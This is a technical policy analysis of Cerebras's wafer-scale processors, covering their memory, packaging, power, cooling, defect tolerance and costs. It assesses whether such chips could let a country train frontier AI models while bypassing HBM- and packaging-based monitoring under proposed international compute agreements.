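# Wafer-scale processors as a way around stacked memory and interposers

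## Why stacked memory and advanced packaging are proposed as checkpoints

A wafer-scale processor is a single chip that takes up nearly a whole silicon wafer, a disc about 30 centimetres across that manufacturers ordinarily cut into dozens of separate chips. The main commercial example is the WSE-3, from the American company Cerebras. Its fast memory sits on the same silicon as its processing cores, so Cerebras can leave out two parts that nearly every other leading AI chip contains: stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the interposer, a thin layer of fine wiring that joins those stacks to a processor.

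Researchers have drafted several international agreements that would cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. Under such a cap, each country would need a way to check that the others comply. Only three companies make competitive HBM, and one dominates the packaging that uses interposers, so some drafters want to put monitors at those steps. To judge such a plan, an analyst has to ask whether a country could train a frontier model (one near the most capable of its time) on hardware that avoids those monitors, and what that would cost.

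### How an ordinary AI chip goes together

Manufacturers print a chip by projecting light through a patterned mask onto the wafer, one rectangle at a time. The largest rectangle that current machines can print, the reticle field, measures 858 square millimetres, according to *Cerebras*, a technical analysis of the company by Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026). *Wafer-scale Computing* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a chip's computing power as its transistor density multiplied by its area. Density now improves slowly and the reticle limits the area, so designers who want a more powerful product usually place several pieces of silicon (dies) in one package and wire them together.

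Memory is also limited by chip area. Designers can build SRAM from the same transistors as the processor and put it right beside the cores. It is very fast, but each bit normally takes six transistors, and a typical large processor has room for only some hundreds of megabytes. DRAM needs one transistor and a tiny capacitor per bit, so it fits far more data into a given area and costs much less. But manufacturers make DRAM by a different process, on separate chips, and the connection to the processor becomes the slow part and also uses energy. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts a 64-bit read from off-chip DRAM at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, against a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. Those figures describe an older generation of chips, and HBM narrows the gap but does not close it.

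HBM is DRAM arranged to shorten the connection. Manufacturers stack DRAM dies and run electrical paths vertically through the silicon, as the memory maker Micron explains. A stack of the newest generation, HBM4, moves more than 2.8 terabytes per second. A 12-layer stack of the previous generation, HBM3E, holds 36 gigabytes, and Nvidia's B300 places eight of them around one processor for a total of 288 gigabytes.

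The memory stacks have to sit within millimetres of the processor because thousands of parallel wires connect them, and these wires are too fine for conventional packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes the usual solution, in which the processor and the stacks sit side by side on a silicon interposer, and short, dense wiring in the interposer connects them. The Taiwanese contract manufacturer TSMC sells this packaging as CoWoS.

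The table compares the kinds of memory. The capacities and the WSE-3's speed come from Xie and colleagues, and the HBM speed comes from Micron.

| | SRAM | HBM | Ordinary DRAM (DDR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it sits | On the processor's own silicon | In the same package, beside the processor | On modules elsewhere in the server |
| Capacity | Hundreds of megabytes on a typical large chip; 44 GB on a WSE-3 | 36 GB per HBM3E stack; 288 GB with eight stacks | 6 TB in the server that accompanies a Cerebras system |
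| Speed | 21,000 TB/s on a WSE-3 | Over 2.8 TB/s per HBM4 stack | About 0.6 TB/s for a server processor with 12 DDR5 channels |
| Cost per bit | Highest | In between | Lowest |

A whole wafer of SRAM therefore holds little more data than one HBM stack, and an eight-stack package holds about 6.5 times as much as the wafer. But the WSE-3's memory moves roughly 900 times as much data per second as eight HBM4 stacks. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* presents HBM as the compromise between SRAM's speed and DDR's cheap capacity, which explains its popularity.

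### What fills the memory

Patel and Singh use the roofline model, a standard formula, to show when memory limits a processor's speed. Achievable speed is at most min(P, B × I), where P is the processor's peak number of operations per second, B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I is the number of operations the program performs per byte fetched. When I is small, memory bandwidth limits the speed and much of the arithmetic hardware sits idle.

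Memory bandwidth especially limits inference, the running of a trained model. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor reads all the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) once. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights, which occupy 140 GB at two bytes each. Eight HBM4 stacks deliver about 22.4 TB/s, so a single user can get at most 160 tokens per second, however fast the processor does arithmetic. DDR at 0.6 TB/s would allow about four.

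Serving many users together lets them share each read of the weights, but each request also needs its own KV cache. The cache holds intermediate results (keys and values) for all the earlier tokens of a conversation so the processor doesn't have to recompute them. At two bytes per number, it takes 2 × L × h × d × n × 2 bytes for a model with L layers and h key-value heads of d numbers each, and a conversation of n tokens. For Llama 3 70B, Patel and Singh get 1.3 GB at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB at 128,000, so four conversations of the longer length take more memory than the model's weights.

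Training needs more memory per weight than inference because the machine must also store the weight's gradient (the correction that the latest batch of data suggests) and the running averages that the optimizer, the algorithm applying the corrections, carries from step to step. In a common recipe, which pairs the Adam optimizer with a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, this training state takes 16 bytes per weight: two for the working copy, two for the gradient, four for a high-precision copy and four for each of two averages. A model of 70 billion weights then needs 1.12 TB, eight times its size at inference and about as much as four 288 GB packages hold. The machine must also store activations, the intermediate results of the pass through the model's layers, until the backward pass has used them to compute the gradients. Engineers can save memory by discarding some activations, but recomputing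 them takes extra operations.

Memory bandwidth limits training less than inference, however, because training processes long sequences in parallel and performs many operations with each weight it fetches. Patel and Singh class the similar phase of inference, when the model takes in a whole prompt at once, as limited by arithmetic. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the usual argument for HBM in commercial terms, arguing that no company at the scale of the big AI developers can tolerate processors that spend 90 percent of their time waiting for slow memory. That is surely right about companies, but a government running a secret project might tolerate processors that are often idle, and slow memory would hinder training less to begin with. HBM makes AI chips economical, but that does not mean training requires it.

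### Few makers, and few other customers

Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make HBM at a competitive scale. *High Bandwidth Memory*, a RAND Corporation primer by Freed, Pilz and colleagues (2026), locates the critical manufacturing in a handful of East Asian facilities. Newcomers struggle because they have to thin a dozen dies, drill fine vertical connections through them and bond them together, and one bad layer can spoil a stack. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *Export Controls and HBM* estimated that the Chinese memory maker CXMT would need roughly six to eight years to catch up with existing advanced HBM, though the article is undated and the figure may be out of date. The same article points out that many of the tools for HBM are also used in processor manufacturing and advanced packaging, so restrictions on one tend to slow the others. Hu and colleagues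 note that silicon interposers depend on a chip foundry's own production process, which makes them much more expensive than ordinary package substrates and keeps most packaging firms out.

Stacked memory (HBM) and advanced packaging appeal to inspectors partly because few companies make them, and partly because most of the output goes into AI chips. Advanced processors also come from very few factories, but those factories make chips for many other products. Epoch AI estimates that the four leading American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, with much of the rest going into phones, PCs and networking equipment. The same four took roughly 80 to 85 percent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output after its expansion in 2025, and nearly all the HBM in the second half of that year. A monitor at an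 HBM plant therefore sees almost nothing except AI hardware, while one at a logic plant has to pick out about one wafer in nine. Spending on HBM is also easy to notice, since it had grown to about two-thirds of the component cost of these chips by the end of 2025.

HBM is also a convenient checkpoint because it exists as a separate product before anyone attaches it to a processor. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* gives this as the reason the United States could restrict its sale to China at all. However, a check at the factory gate would miss any stacks shipped before monitoring began. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just ahead of the restrictions. At eight stacks per package, that would equip 875,000 processors.

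### The proposals

The basic reason for watching hardware is that computing equipment is a physical asset, so governments can place verifiable controls on it more easily than on data or algorithms (Harack, Trager and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says a verifier must rule out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips.

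In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips through their supply chain to hunting for secret facilities, because covert sites may escape detection and developers are learning to spread one training run over many smaller sites. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask at what size each kind of enforcement stops working. Satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A public catalogue of the largest data centres accounts for only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If every new chip is monitored from the moment it leaves the factory, the search for hidden sites has to succeed only once, at the start of the agreement. An unmonitored source of chips would make enforcement depend on the search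 again, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search to fail first as the permitted amount of computing power falls.

Koopmanschap and Barten think production tracking would be sufficient today because production is concentrated in a few companies: TSMC dominates CoWoS and advanced logic, three companies make HBM, and the Dutch firm ASML has a monopoly on the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest features. They judge that nobody could currently build a covert factory for frontier chips. Of the eight proposals they compare, six include production tracking and three include inspections of chip factories.

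The most explicit text is a draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025). It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities. Article VI would extend monitoring to the fabrication of HBM and logic chips, and to testing, packaging and assembly. Production of AI chips would stop where monitoring is not feasible. In their notes, Scher and colleagues say that inspectors could recognise today's AI chips by their large HBM capacity and specialised matrix-multiplication circuits, among other signs, but concede that designs will change. They leave the exact definition of an AI chip to an unwritten annex. That definition matters because a WSE-3 has the matrix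 circuits but no HBM.

Other proposals place checks at several points in the supply chain. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) outlines a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency that would keep a registry of chip output, specifications and sales, and trace manufacturing tools and components. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists surveillance to detect new factories, on-site inspections, and controls on inputs that include EUV machines and plain silicon wafers. Processors without HBM would still be subject to these measures.

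### No HBM, no interposer, no DRAM

Descriptions of wafer-scale hardware often run together three claims that have different consequences for an inspector.

The WSE-3 has no HBM. Making such a chip doesn't require the three memory makers' HBM production lines, and an inspector who identifies AI chips by their HBM would miss it.

The WSE-3 also has no interposer, but a processor can use HBM without a full interposer if engineers connect the two through small silicon bridges set into the package substrate. A processor without an interposer can still depend on advanced packaging. Hu and colleagues describe two other families of packaging: organic substrates, which are cheap but carry sparser wiring, and fan-out packaging, in which the manufacturer deposits thin wiring layers that spread the connections beyond the edge of the die. Tesla's Dojo training tile, which joins 25 separately made dies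 on a wafer-sized carrier, has no conventional interposer but still depends on advanced packaging. Inspectors who counted only interposers would miss it, but they would find it by monitoring all of TSMC's advanced packaging lines.

Cerebras's systems use DRAM, so the strongest claim, that wafer-scale processors use none, is false for them. Xie and colleagues report that each system comes with a separate server containing 6 TB of DDR5, which holds the overflow of the KV cache. DDR goes into servers of every kind, so a purchase of it reveals little about the buyer's purpose. A machine with no DRAM would have to hold its entire training state and its activations in SRAM, the most expensive memory per bit, and a government trying to avoid a check on HBM has no reason to build one.

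A wafer-scale processor must be made in a logic factory, whatever memory it uses. TSMC makes the WSE-3 on its five-nanometre process. Most current AI chips use the same process family, which Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants support. Their Article VI covers those plants as well. A design without HBM or an interposer can therefore avoid the two most selective checks but not the least selective one, where the inspector must recognise it among wafers for phones and PCs. Its chance of going unnoticed depends largely on how many wafers a frontier training run would need, which depends on how the chip is made and how much of each wafer works.

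## How a processor is made from one whole wafer

TSMC starts making the WSE-3 in the same way as other chips. The process first differs in the strips between neighbouring dies, and almost every step is different after the wafer leaves the foundry.

### At the foundry

An ordinary wafer holds many copies of one die, separated by scribe lines, the narrow strips where a saw later cuts the dies apart (dicing). The foundry puts its test structures in these strips. Technicians then test the dies, discard the bad ones and bond each good one to an interposer beside its HBM stacks.

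TSMC also prints the WSE-3 as identical fields, 84 of them in a 12 by 7 grid, as Xie and colleagues describe. The finished chip is a square 21.5 centimetres on a side, or 46,225 square millimetres, so each field covers about 550 square millimetres, well under the reticle limit of 858. The corners of the square reach the rim of a 30-centimetre wafer, and the curved pieces outside it are wasted, so the chip uses about 65 percent of the wafer's area. The 72 Nvidia H100 dies cut from a wafer in the normal way use about 83 percent.

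TSMC then runs metal wires across the scribe lines. These wires let cores on neighbouring dies exchange data as fast as cores on the same die, according to *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with NVIDIA GPU-Based Systems* (Kundu, Kaur and colleagues, 2025). The signals travel a very short distance and need none of the transceiver circuits that drive data from one chip to another, which saves power. Cerebras (2026) writes in the prospectus for its May stock market listing that the foundry makes the connections during fabrication and that Cerebras could use existing processes. If so, a factory that can already make five-nanometre chips would need the design and some process development, but no new type of machine.

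Every field has to be identical because a wire leaving the right edge of one die must meet a matching wire on the left edge of the next. Xie and colleagues explain that changing masks partway through printing a wafer to give the outer fields a different design would risk breaking those connections. Cerebras therefore can't devote the rim of the wafer to circuits for outside communication, which is one reason its off-wafer bandwidth is low.

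A wafer-scale processor keeps its dies together on the wafer and connects them with wires across the scribe lines, which replace the interposer. SRAM takes up about half the silicon area and replaces the HBM. Production therefore skips dicing into dies, die bonding, the interposer and HBM attachment. Cerebras cannot discard bad dies before assembly, so it builds spare cores into the chip and orders custom masks to wire around the faulty cores.

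Cerebras states in the prospectus that Advanced Semiconductor Engineering (ASE), a Taiwanese packaging firm, handles some specialised processes. These include depositing redistribution layers on the wafer, which are thin wiring layers like those in fan-out packaging. Despite this outside work, the WSE-3 doesn't use any of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. Cerebras does the final packaging, assembly and testing in Sunnyvale, California.

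### Why the wafer cannot go into an ordinary package

When heated, silicon expands by roughly 3 parts per million per degree and a typical circuit board by roughly 15. If both warm by 50 degrees, the board grows by about 600 parts per million more than the chip. The resulting shift is proportional to the distance from the centre. At the edge of an ordinary large die, 14 millimetres out, it is about 8 micrometres, and the joints can flex that far. At the edge of a WSE-3, 107 millimetres out, it is about 65 micrometres, more than half the width of a typical solder bump, and it is larger still at the corners. Kundu and colleagues conclude that conventional attachment would break some of the connections, and Xie and colleagues conclude that the mismatch would crack a conventional package.

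Cerebras does without a package. It mounts the wafer directly on a circuit board as part of a clamped stack that it calls the engine block. The stack has four layers:

1. a copper cold plate, which takes away the heat
2. the wafer
3. a compliant connector, a flexible sheet that carries current and signals while absorbing sideways movement
4. the circuit board

Fasteners press the stack together and spread the force, so pressure holds the contacts together without solder. The cold plate is polished on the side facing the wafer, and the two surfaces slide against each other as they expand. Cerebras had to invent the connector material. It also had to build its own assembly machines and alignment fixtures because, according to Kundu and colleagues, no existing machinery could assemble such a package.

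One difficult assembly step at the end thus replaces the four conventional steps that disappear at the foundry. A government that copied the design could buy the printed wafers from any capable foundry willing to make them, but it would have to develop this assembly itself or get it from Cerebras. The principle is public, and Cerebras holds 96 patents that generally cover the design, fabrication, assembly, packaging and cooling of such processors, among other things. But patents do not convey the tolerances and factory experience that make the assembly work reliably. Kundu and colleagues also leave its long-term reliability an open question.

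### Power through one face, heat through the other

Xie and colleagues estimate that a WSE-3 uses about 25 kilowatts. It runs at about one volt, and since power is voltage times current, it needs around 25,000 amperes. Delivering the same power at 50 volts takes only 500 amperes. The heat lost in a conductor grows with the square of the current, so the loss in a given conductor is 2,500 times smaller. The engineers therefore keep the voltage high for as much of the route as possible and lower it right next to the wafer.

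Chips below the reticle limit mostly receive power from their edges. On a wafer, current entering from the edges would lose too much voltage before it reached the cores in the centre. Cerebras instead delivers power through the circuit board, perpendicular to the wafer's surface, so that every part of the wafer has a supply directly behind it.

In the CS-3, the computer that Cerebras builds around a WSE-3, twelve 3.3-kilowatt power supplies deliver 50 volts to twelve distribution boards. Each board feeds a row of seven power modules made by the American company Vicor, which gives 84 modules for the wafer's 84 fields. The final conversion, from 12 volts to one, happens on the circuit board, on the side opposite the wafer. Kundu and colleagues count more than 300 voltage regulators, while Xie and colleagues count 84 modules. The two numbers are compatible if each module contains about four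 regulators, though neither team says so. Xie and colleagues think Vicor's parts cost nearly as much per system as the wafer, for which TSMC nominally charges around $20,000.

The heat leaves through the opposite face. Spread over the whole chip, 25 kilowatts comes to about 54 watts per square centimetre. An H100 can draw 700 watts for a die of 814 square millimetres, or about 86 watts per square centimetre, though some of that goes to its memory. The wafer is hard to cool because of its size. According to Xie and colleagues, Cerebras rejected air cooling because the usual heat spreader for a large chip would dry out. The spreader is a flat chamber in which liquid evaporates over the hot spots and seeps back through a wick, and at 21.5 centimetres the wick cannot return the liquid fast enough. Water cooling can leave one side of the wafer hotter than the other, because the water warms up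 on its way across. Cerebras's founders list this among the problems nobody knew how to solve when they began.

The CS-3 pumps about 100 litres of water a minute through fine channels in the back of the copper plate. At that rate, 25 kilowatts of heat warms the water by only about 3.6 degrees. Nvidia's reference design for its GB200 NVL72 rack uses about 1.5 litres a minute per kilowatt, compared with 4 for the CS-3, so its water would warm by nearly 10 degrees.

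The CS-3 also needs colder water, at around 21°C, while Nvidia's rack accepts up to 45°C. Water at 45°C can be cooled by the outside air for much of the year without refrigeration. Cerebras's data centre in Oklahoma has a chiller plant rated to remove about 21 megawatts of heat (6,000 tons). The plant produces water at 5°C, which a heat exchanger warms before it goes to the machines.

Kundu and colleagues estimate the CS-3's power at 23 kilowatts for the complete system, while Xie and colleagues estimate 25 kilowatts for the wafer alone. They cannot both be right, because the system includes the wafer. The 23-kilowatt figure may be carried over from the previous model, the CS-2, for which Gwennap's *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* reports a maximum of 23 kilowatts. The gap hardly matters for planning. A CS-3 takes up about a third of a standard rack, and Cerebras puts two in each.

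### Earlier attempts, and three generations that worked

Engineers knew the advantages of a wafer-sized chip long before anyone could sell one. The best-known attempt was by Trilogy Systems, co-founded in 1980 by Gene Amdahl, a designer of IBM's mainframe computers. Trilogy wanted to build an IBM-compatible mainframe from chips 2.5 inches (6.4 centimetres) on a side. These were enormous for the time, but less than a tenth of the area of a WSE-3. Kundu and colleagues say only that the company met several obstacles it could not solve then. The failure is usually attributed to manufacturing. Trilogy had built in too few spare circuits to rescue a useful share of its chips, and the layers of wiring tended to peel apart. It gave up the mainframe in 1984. Researchers kept working on the idea, and one presented a massively parallel wafer-scale processor at a 1990 conference on wafer-scale integration.

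Cerebras writes in its prospectus that every earlier effort to commercialise the technique failed, and that its own engineers also failed for a long time. Nobody else has brought a wafer-scale processor to market, which supports the main claim, though a company selling shares has reason to stress how hard its product is to copy. Andrew Feldman and his co-founders started work in 2016 and delivered their first systems in 2020, so a well-funded team with access to TSMC needed about four years.

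One change since Trilogy was the kind of program the processor had to run. A mainframe processor is made of many different specialised parts, and a fault in one can disable the whole machine. An AI processor can consist of hundreds of thousands of copies of one small core, any of which can stand in for another. Cerebras has used this approach on three generations of TSMC's process.

| | WSE-1 | WSE-2 | WSE-3 |
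|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
| TSMC process | 16 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
| Area | 46,225 mm² | 46,225 mm² | 46,225 mm² |
| Transistors | 1.2 trillion | 2.6 trillion | 4 trillion |
| Cores | 400,000 | 850,000 | 900,000 |
| SRAM | 18 GB | 40 GB | 44 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 9 PB/s | 20 PB/s | 21 PB/s |

Kundu and colleagues say the WSE-1 was made on a 14-nanometre process, but Cerebras says 16. The processor's area cannot grow while wafers stay the same size, so each improvement has had to come from a finer process. The latest move to a finer process raised the transistor count by about half but the SRAM by only a tenth.

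The WSE-1 was made on a 16-nanometre process, two generations behind the current one. Wafer-scale integration itself therefore doesn't require the most advanced factories, although an older process gives a much weaker processor.

### The CS-4

In August 2026 Cerebras introduced the CS-4, a successor to the CS-3 that holds three wafers in one rack. In its press release, Cerebras (2026) calls the processor, the WSE-3 Turbo, new, but the listed transistors, cores, area and SRAM are the same as the WSE-3's. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, describe it as the same five-nanometre chip at twice the clock speed. Memory bandwidth doubles to 43.2 petabytes per second because the SRAM runs off that clock, and off-wafer bandwidth also doubles. The 44 GB capacity is unchanged. Cerebras plans to stack DRAM on a later wafer, in a system two generations away.

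Running the clock twice as fast takes about twice the power. Xie, Shan and Chu put the rack at 125 to 135 kilowatts, or 42 to 45 kilowatts per wafer. The engineers had to rebuild the power supply to deliver that much power, and StorageReview reports that they moved the voltage regulators 100 times closer to the silicon than on a typical server board. Each wafer now stands upright in a removable module that Cerebras calls a backpack. Power enters from the front, the cooling sits behind, and the network connections attach at the top and bottom edges. The pumps and heat exchangers have moved out of the rack, since newer data centres supply cooling liquid themselves. Cerebras has also halved the number of components. A technician can plug a finished backpack into a rack that already has its power equipment.

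Each operation uses about as much energy on the CS-4 as on the CS-3. Xie, Shan and Chu see at best a slight improvement in performance per watt, while Cerebras advertises up to ten times more throughput per watt. Cerebras's figure is for complete installations that serve finished models, where software and other chips that take over part of the work can add a great deal. For a training run, Xie, Shan and Chu's hardware figure is the safer guide. By that figure, the CS-4 needs half as many wafers as the CS-3 for the same work but almost as much electricity, so a developer short of foundry capacity would gain much more from it than one short of power.

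### Petaflops with and without the zeros

Cerebras advertises 125 petaflops for the WSE-3, that is 125 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The wafer can't actually perform that many. Training and running a neural network consist mostly of multiplying numbers and adding up the results, and when one of the numbers is zero the product adds nothing. Cerebras's cores can skip such operations wherever they occur, and the company counts the skipped ones as done. If only one multiplication in eight involves no zero, a wafer that performs 15.6 petaflops finishes the job as quickly as a 125-petaflop machine that works through every zero:

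sparse throughput = dense throughput × sparsity ratio

125 = 15.6 × 8

The dense figure is the one that matters for a frontier training run, unless the developer can skip seven-eighths of the arithmetic without harming the model. Nvidia also advertises sparse figures, but they are only twice its dense figures.

Cerebras leaves dense performance out of its public marketing, so analysts have to estimate it by assuming a ratio of sparse to dense performance. Xie and colleagues use 8 to 1 for the WSE-3, which gives 15.6 petaflops. They say the ratio was 10 to 1 for the WSE-2, and applying that older ratio to the WSE-3 gives 12.5 petaflops. Using the lower figure raises estimates of the wafers needed for a training run by 25 percent.

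The WSE-2 provides a rough check on the two estimates for the WSE-3. Gwennap gives the WSE-2's throughput as 7.5 petaflops, or 8.8 billion operations per second for each of its 850,000 cores. The WSE-3 would do 17.4 billion per core at 15.6 petaflops, and 13.9 billion at 12.5. The higher rate is almost exactly double the WSE-2's, as expected if the designers doubled the width of each core's arithmetic unit and kept the same clock speed. The lower rate would need a slower clock or a less simple design change. That makes 15.6 the better estimate, though 12.5 is still useful as a pessimistic case. The CS-4's 750 petaflops is also a sparse figure, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*. At 8 to 1, it comes to about 94 dense petaflops per rack, or 31 per wafer.

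Mixing sparse and dense figures can distort a comparison. Kundu and colleagues compare a rack of two CS-3s, at 250 petaflops, with a rack of 32 H100s, at 32 petaflops, and find the Cerebras rack nearly eight times faster on 16-bit arithmetic. But the 250 is a sparse figure and the 32 is a dense one. On dense arithmetic, the Cerebras rack reaches 31 petaflops, almost level with Nvidia's 32. The racks also draw similar power, at 46 kilowatts for Cerebras and 41.6 for Nvidia.

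The comparison per wafer is worse for Cerebras. At one petaflop per chip, the 72 H100 dies on a wafer would deliver 72 petaflops if they all worked, 4.6 times as much as a WSE-3 and 2.3 times as much as the faster-clocked version in the CS-4. A government that used wafer-scale processors to avoid HBM would therefore need more logic wafers for the same amount of arithmetic. The number of extra wafers depends on the share of the H100 dies that a foundry has to throw away.

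## How defects are handled and what that costs

Chip factories leave some fatal flaws on every wafer, such as a speck of dust in the wrong place or a wire that failed to print. The defect density of a process, D, is the average number of these flaws per square millimetre. If the flaws land at random and independently, the number on an area A follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of D × A, and the chance that the area has none is e^(−D × A).

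TSMC's five-nanometre process reportedly has about 0.001 defects per square millimetre, according to Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025), the company's own account of its method. At that density, an 800-square-millimetre die has 0.8 defects on average, and 45 percent of such dies have none. A wafer-scale processor of 46,225 square millimetres has about 46 on average, and the chance that it has none is about 1 in 10²⁰.

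The 45 percent roughly matches experience. Xie and colleagues say that processors near the reticle limit typically have a sort yield (the share of dies that pass electrical tests on the wafer) well below 50 percent. Chip companies improve on this by selling damaged dies. When one core of Intel's two-core Core Duo failed, Intel switched it off and sold the chip as a Core Solo. Nvidia builds 144 cores into every H100 and enables only 132, so a die with up to 12 bad cores can still be sold as the top model. Cerebras does the same with many more, much smaller cores.

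### Tiny cores and spare rows

A defect usually disables the whole core it lands on, so a chip with smaller cores loses less silicon per defect. Cerebras puts a WSE-3 core at about 0.05 square millimetres, which matches the chip's area divided by its 970,000 cores (0.048). Its figure for an H100 core, about 6 square millimetres, is too high. Each core would take up only 5.7 even if cores filled the whole die, and Cerebras concedes that other circuits may occupy up to half of it. A defect therefore disables roughly 60 to 120 times as much silicon on an H100 as on a WSE-3, which is still a large advantage for the WSE-3 and close to the hundredfold one in Cerebras's title.

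A dead core also leaves a gap in the grid. The cores pass data to their neighbours, and software is much easier to write for a grid with no gaps. Lal's *Cerebras WSE-3* uses a Cerebras white paper to model how the chip closes the gaps. The model is one person's reconstruction, but it reproduces the published core counts.

In Lal's model each of the 84 dies has 68 columns and 170 rows of cores, and 12 of the rows are spare. Ordinary links join each core to its neighbours. Extra links let data jump over one failed core in the same column, or move up or down a row while crossing to the next column. When a core fails, the next one down takes over its work, the work of every core below that also shifts down one place, and the column uses up one of its 12 spares. This leaves the software a complete grid of 68 by 158 cores on each die, or about 900,000 cores across all 84.

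A column cannot be repaired if it has more than 12 dead cores, or if two dead cores are adjacent, because the extra links cannot reach past two in a row. One such column ruins its die, and because the die cannot be cut out, it ruins the whole wafer.

We can calculate the yield by hand from these rules. The chance that a given core is dead is about D times its area, or 0.001 × 0.044 = 0.000044 with Lal's slightly smaller core. The wafer has about 965,000 pairs of vertical neighbours, so the expected number of dead pairs is 965,000 × 0.000044², or about 0.002. Columns with more than 12 dead cores are too rare to matter, so TSMC would lose about one wafer in 500 to dead pairs. The table gives the same calculation for a process with ten times as many defects, and for a design with cores of one square millimetre and two spare rows in every 30.

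| Defects per mm² | 800 mm² die without spare cores | Wafer with 0.044 mm² cores | Wafer with 1 mm² cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 45% | 99.8% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 0.03% | 83% | Under 1% |

On a mature process, Cerebras could use cores 20 times larger and still get a good yield. The tiny cores matter more on a process with a high defect density, where the design would still work on most wafers. A foundry with such a process might find a wafer-scale processor easier to make in useful numbers than a large GPU, although a GPU's spare cores would raise its yield well above the figure in the table.

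The 99.8 percent figure is a best case because it assumes that defects land independently. Real defects often cluster, and Cerebras admits that a cluster could overwhelm the spares and disable the whole chip. A scratch only 0.2 millimetres long, if it ran down a column, would disable two neighbouring cores, which under Lal's rules would make the wafer unusable.

Memory needs protection as well, since SRAM covers about half of the chip and so has about half of the flaws. Memory makers have long built spare rows and columns of cells into their chips to replace those that fail testing. WikiChip Fuse's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* described the first WSE's whole approach to yield as borrowed from memory makers. The WSE-3 also has redundant memory cells, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO*. If a core has more bad cells than its spares can replace, Cerebras can presumably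 treat the whole core as defective, because each core has its own private memory.

### What the spares and the small cores cost

Cerebras enables 900,000 of the 970,000 cores, or 93 percent. The other 70,000 cover about 3,300 square millimetres, the area of four H100 dies. Each core has 48 kilobytes of memory, according to *CBRS*, a third-party summary of a stock-research report by the newsletter Irrational Analysis, so the disabled cores contain about 3.4 GB that programs can't use.

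That is a very large reserve for 46 defects. Under Lal's rules, two spare rows in 170 (1.2 percent of the cores) would handle random flaws almost as well as 12. Cerebras started close to that level, with spare cores and links taking up 1.5 percent of the first WSE, according to a 2019 talk by the company's chief architect (AIwire, 2019). The share has since grown almost fivefold.

Cerebras may have wanted more protection against clusters of defects, or against faults that appear later. More likely, many cores on a finished wafer work, but badly. *CBRS* describes tests for cores that run too hot, run too slowly or behave unreliably. Transistors vary across a wafer, and a processor made from the whole wafer contains all of that variation. Cerebras can switch off the worst cores, but it still has to set clock speeds and voltages that suit the rest. According to *CBRS*, Irrational Analysis considers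 this calibration, rather than routing around dead cores, the company's most underrated achievement.

Cerebras holds back 7 percent of its cores, slightly less than Nvidia, which leaves 12 of 144 idle, or 8 percent. Using small cores reduces performance per unit area much more. On dense arithmetic, a WSE-3 performs about 0.34 trillion operations per second per square millimetre and an H100 about 1.2 trillion. Part of this gap comes from the area that Cerebras gives to SRAM, but Xie and colleagues attribute much of it to the small cores that the defect scheme requires. Bigger arithmetic units fit more multiplications into the same area and need less circuitry for control and data movement. *CBRS* also describes a drawback in software, because a compiler has to divide every job among hundreds of thousands of cores with very little memory each.

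### New masks for every batch

Foundries make a chip's transistors first, then add the metal wiring in layers above them. Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras orders a new set of masks for the upper metal layers of each batch of wafers, so that the wiring avoids defective areas. Ordinary customers pay for one set of masks and spread its cost over the whole life of a product. Xie and colleagues say the extra masks materially increase the price of the wafer but give no figure.

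Cerebras changes the masks once per batch because wafers in the same batch are more alike than wafers from different batches. The masks therefore can't deal with random defects, since a batch usually has 25 wafers and the 46 or so flaws on each one fall in different places. The masks also print the same pattern on all 84 fields of a wafer. They can correct weaknesses that recur at the same spot, but the chip's switchable links have to deal with defects caused by stray dust. Cerebras's own account describes only the switchable links, and it says the system can reconfigure them automatically when it detects a fault.

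A government copying the design may therefore be able to do without the custom masks, though it would lose some speed or some wafers. If it did order them, the foundry's records would contain a regular stream of new masks for an unchanged chip, which would be unusual.

### The wafer is a small part of the bill

Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for a CS-3 and its accompanying server cost $450,000, up from $350,000 before memory prices rose. TSMC's price of around $20,000 per wafer is only about 4 percent of that. The server's 6 TB of DRAM evidently accounts for much of the total.

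Irrational Analysis arrived at a much lower figure in May 2026. The newsletter's author is an anonymous hardware engineer who also trades semiconductor shares. The estimate, as *CBRS* sets it out, is:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Wafer | $25,000 |
| Power delivery | $5,000 |
| Package | $5,000 |
| Testing | $5,000 |
| Subtotal for one packaged wafer | $40,000 |
| Cost per good packaged wafer, if 40% succeed | $100,000 |
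| Cooling and mechanical parts | $30,000 |
| Support servers | $20,000 |
| Chips that convert the wafer's signals to Ethernet | $10,000 |
| Optical transceivers and other IT equipment | $12,000 |
| Total | $172,000 |

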